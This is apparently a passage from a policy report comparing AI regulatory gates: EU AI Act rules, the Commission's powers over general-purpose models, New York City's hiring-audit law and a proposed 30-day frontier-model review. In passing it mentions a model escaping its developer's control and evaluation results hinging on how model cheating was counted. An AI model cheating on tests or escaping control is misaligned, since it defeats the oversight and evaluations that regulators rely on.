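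For most of the listed uses, including benefits, the vendor does the assessment itself. An outside body is involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already needed an outside check under other laws. The vendor of the benefits agent would therefore write the technical file, judge it and sign the declaration. A false declaration would be unlawful, so an honest vendor would not sell a system that failed the check. Stopping a dishonest vendor depends on a national authority noticing the problem. The authority can then order the vendor to correct, withdraw or recall the system. For a large company, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

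Vendors also make the first judgement about whether a listed system is high-risk, and nobody outside the company has to agree before the sale. The Act exempts a system that only does a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, if the vendor documents its reasons. The vendor of the benefits agent might claim that the agent's draft only prepares the caseworker's decision. That would be hard to defend, because a listed system that profiles people, for instance by assessing their economic situation, counts as high-risk whatever its task.

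The Act's waiver is better designed than the one at Homeland Security. A national authority may allow a system onto the market before its assessment is finished, but only for a limited period and for exceptional reasons, such as public security or protecting life and health. The authority must tell the Commission and the other member states, which can object.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the technical standards that would tell vendors how to comply were late. An amending law has postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay was defensible, because vendors could hardly prove that they met unfinished standards. It still leaves a gap, because a system already on the market at the deadline generally comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly.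 Public authorities' systems must comply by 2030 in any case. A benefits agency that buys a system in 2027 should therefore write the Act's requirements into its contract.

### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

The AI Act has no approval step for general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra. Developers must document how their models work, and developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and require a developer to comply or to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability, or order its withdrawal or recall. If a developer refuses access or ignores an order, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

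This is the strongest power any Western regulator has over frontier models, since it covers both what a company discloses and whether the model stays available. But it applies after release. The Commission would normally collect evidence first and may hold talks with the developer, who can promise to fix the problem. If the developer had published the model's weights, a recall could not retrieve copies already downloaded. The Commission is not known to have used the power to restrict a model, though four months is too short to conclude that it never will.

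The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models comes closer to a release gate. Signatories commit to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They set the criteria for acceptable risk themselves, though the Commission can examine how they applied them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

### What happened when employers decided whether they were covered

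The reach of New York City's Local Law 144 depends on the judgement of the employers it regulates. The law, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for race and sex bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

The audit centres on an impact ratio:

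impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.3, and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

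The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule human conclusions. Only the employer knows how much weight its recruiters give a score. US agencies similarly judged whether a system was the "principal basis" of a decision, and many of their systems were no longer classed as high-impact.

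In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers, as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%). The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, since some may have used no such tool and some may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. An outsider can't tell these cases from violations, which is what the title refers to.

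Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools might have been fair, but employers with bad results also had a reason to decide that the law didn't cover them. Suppose half of all tools scored below 0.8, every employer with a better score published its audit, and only one in ten of the others did. About 91% of published audits would then report ratios above 0.8.

A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city had done little to check whether companies were complying. The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department mostly waited for complaints and had received two. When auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, three-quarters were misrouted. Better call handling would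 help only a little, because applicants who get no notice don't know there is anything to complain about.

SB 53 has a narrower version of this weakness. It covers companies based on their computing power and revenue, which are much harder to reinterpret than "substantially assists". But if an unreported incident happens entirely inside a company, the state will probably learn of it only from an employee. Regulators can avoid the New York result by using a definition that outsiders can check. In hiring, the law could cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants and require the employer to file a short statement even when it claims an exemption, so that a missing statement would prove a violation.

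### Should frontier models need approval?

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell set out when society should control a risk in advance and when it is enough to make those who cause harm pay for it. Liability works well if the company knows more about the risk than the regulator does, but badly if the company couldn't pay for the harm or might escape a lawsuit.

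Developers of frontier AI know far more about their models than any government does, which is an argument against requiring approval before release. But suppose a company worth $500 billion could cause $2 trillion of harm, and a court would hold it responsible half the time. It would expect to pay at most $250 billion per catastrophe, an eighth of the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit alone would leave it much less careful than it should be. The case for acting in advance is strong for harms of this kind, also because no payment could make up for deaths on a large scale.

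Companies' main excuse for weakening their own gates is that rivals might not stop. Approval would also remove that excuse, at least within the country that required it. Developers elsewhere could carry on, so some supporters of approval also want an international agreement.

The main technical objection is that nobody knows how to tell a safe frontier model from a dangerous one. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, depended heavily on how it counted cheating. A regulator that had to choose a pass mark today might choose a bad one and then defend it for years, which is the danger Ziosi and colleagues describe. Government approval could also reassure people more than the tests justify, as the Nimrod's safety case did. But the same facts can also be read as a reason for developers not to release a model that nobody can test properly. Which reading is right depends on how bad the harm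 could be, because ignorance is a better reason for caution when a mistake is permanent.

A medical device also has a stated use, so the FDA can check whether a heart valve works as a heart valve. A general-purpose model has millions of uses, and a regulator could never finish approving each one. It would have to limit itself to a few severe dangers, such as a model helping with biological weapons or escaping its developer's control. Uses that need closer review, such as deciding benefit claims, could have their own gates, much as the EU intends.

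The administration objects to required approval mainly because of the cost of delay. Executive Order 14409 begins with a refusal to "stifle" innovation through burdensome regulation. The inequality from the discussion of what gates cost can show how likely a dangerous release would have to be to justify the delay. Suppose one frontier release in 1,000 would cause $1 trillion of harm and the regulator would catch half of these. Approval would then prevent an average of $500 million of harm per release, so a month's delay would be worthwhile if it cost society less than that in lost benefits. If only one release in 10,000 were that dangerous, the figure would fall to $50 million. People who disagree about approval often disagree mainly about this probability, for which there is no good estimate.

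Approval also gives officials a power they can misuse. Large companies can afford to influence the rules and wait out the reviews, so approval may protect them from smaller rivals. A government could also punish a company it disliked by delaying its application. The voluntary framework already has some of these problems, since its criteria are secret and the government helps decide who gets early access. Published criteria, written reasons, deadlines and an appeal to a court would reduce the danger. A regulator would also need staff who understand the models and can afford not to work for the companies that build them.

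US merger law is a model for a compromise. Companies that plan a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. The government can ask for more information, which extends the wait, and can go to court to block the deal. Most mergers go through without trouble. A law for frontier models could make the 30-day review mandatory, start it before internal deployment, and pause the review period until the developer had provided all the evidence on a published list. The regulator could then refuse a release for a failed test or missing evidence, without proving that a catastrophe was imminent.

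This would be a better gate than anything now in force in the US, and much less burdensome than a full licence. It would not catch a model that starts behaving badly after 30 days, so a regulator would still need the power to withdraw a model later. The law would also have to specify whether a release could go ahead if the regulator missed its deadline. Automatic approval would let models through just because the regulator was short of staff, but if refusal were the default, the regulator could block every release by doing nothing. The fairest rule is probably to let the regulator extend the review once, in writing, and then require it to decide.

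The table compares the powers in this section, including those that are not yet in force.

| Rule | Trigger | Evidence | Who decides | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA approval of the riskiest devices | The manufacturer wants to sell | Clinical and technical data | The FDA | Yes, before sale |
| Executive Order 14409 | The developer volunteers a model | Classified cyber benchmark; up to 30 days of access | The NSA director decides only whether the model is "covered" | None |
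| White House accord | The company has signed | Internal controls and an outside auditor | The company and its board committee | Only the company's own |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced (not law) | Imminent catastrophic risk | IVO findings, incident reports | The Secretary of Commerce | Yes, also during development; a final order lasts 90 days unless renewed |
| California's SB 53 | A new or modified frontier model | Published framework and transparency report | The company; the attorney general can sue | None for a bad result; penalties for breaking the law |
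| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A large developer's frontier models; safety incidents | Published framework and incident reports | The company; the state can seek penalties | None for a bad result |
| Illinois's SB 315, audits from 2028 | Each year | Independent audit | The auditor reports; the company decides on releases | None from the audit itself |
| EU high-risk rules, from December 2027 and August 2028 | Sale or substantial modification | Conformity assessment | Usually the vendor; sometimes an outside body; national authorities afterwards | Yes, before sale in law; withdrawal afterwards |
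| EU rules for general-purpose models | Non-compliance or a serious systemic risk | Documents and the Commission's own evaluation | The European Commission | Yes, after release |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | The employer judges that its tool is covered | Bias audit from the past year | The employer; the city can impose penalties | A missing audit bars use; a bad one doesn't |
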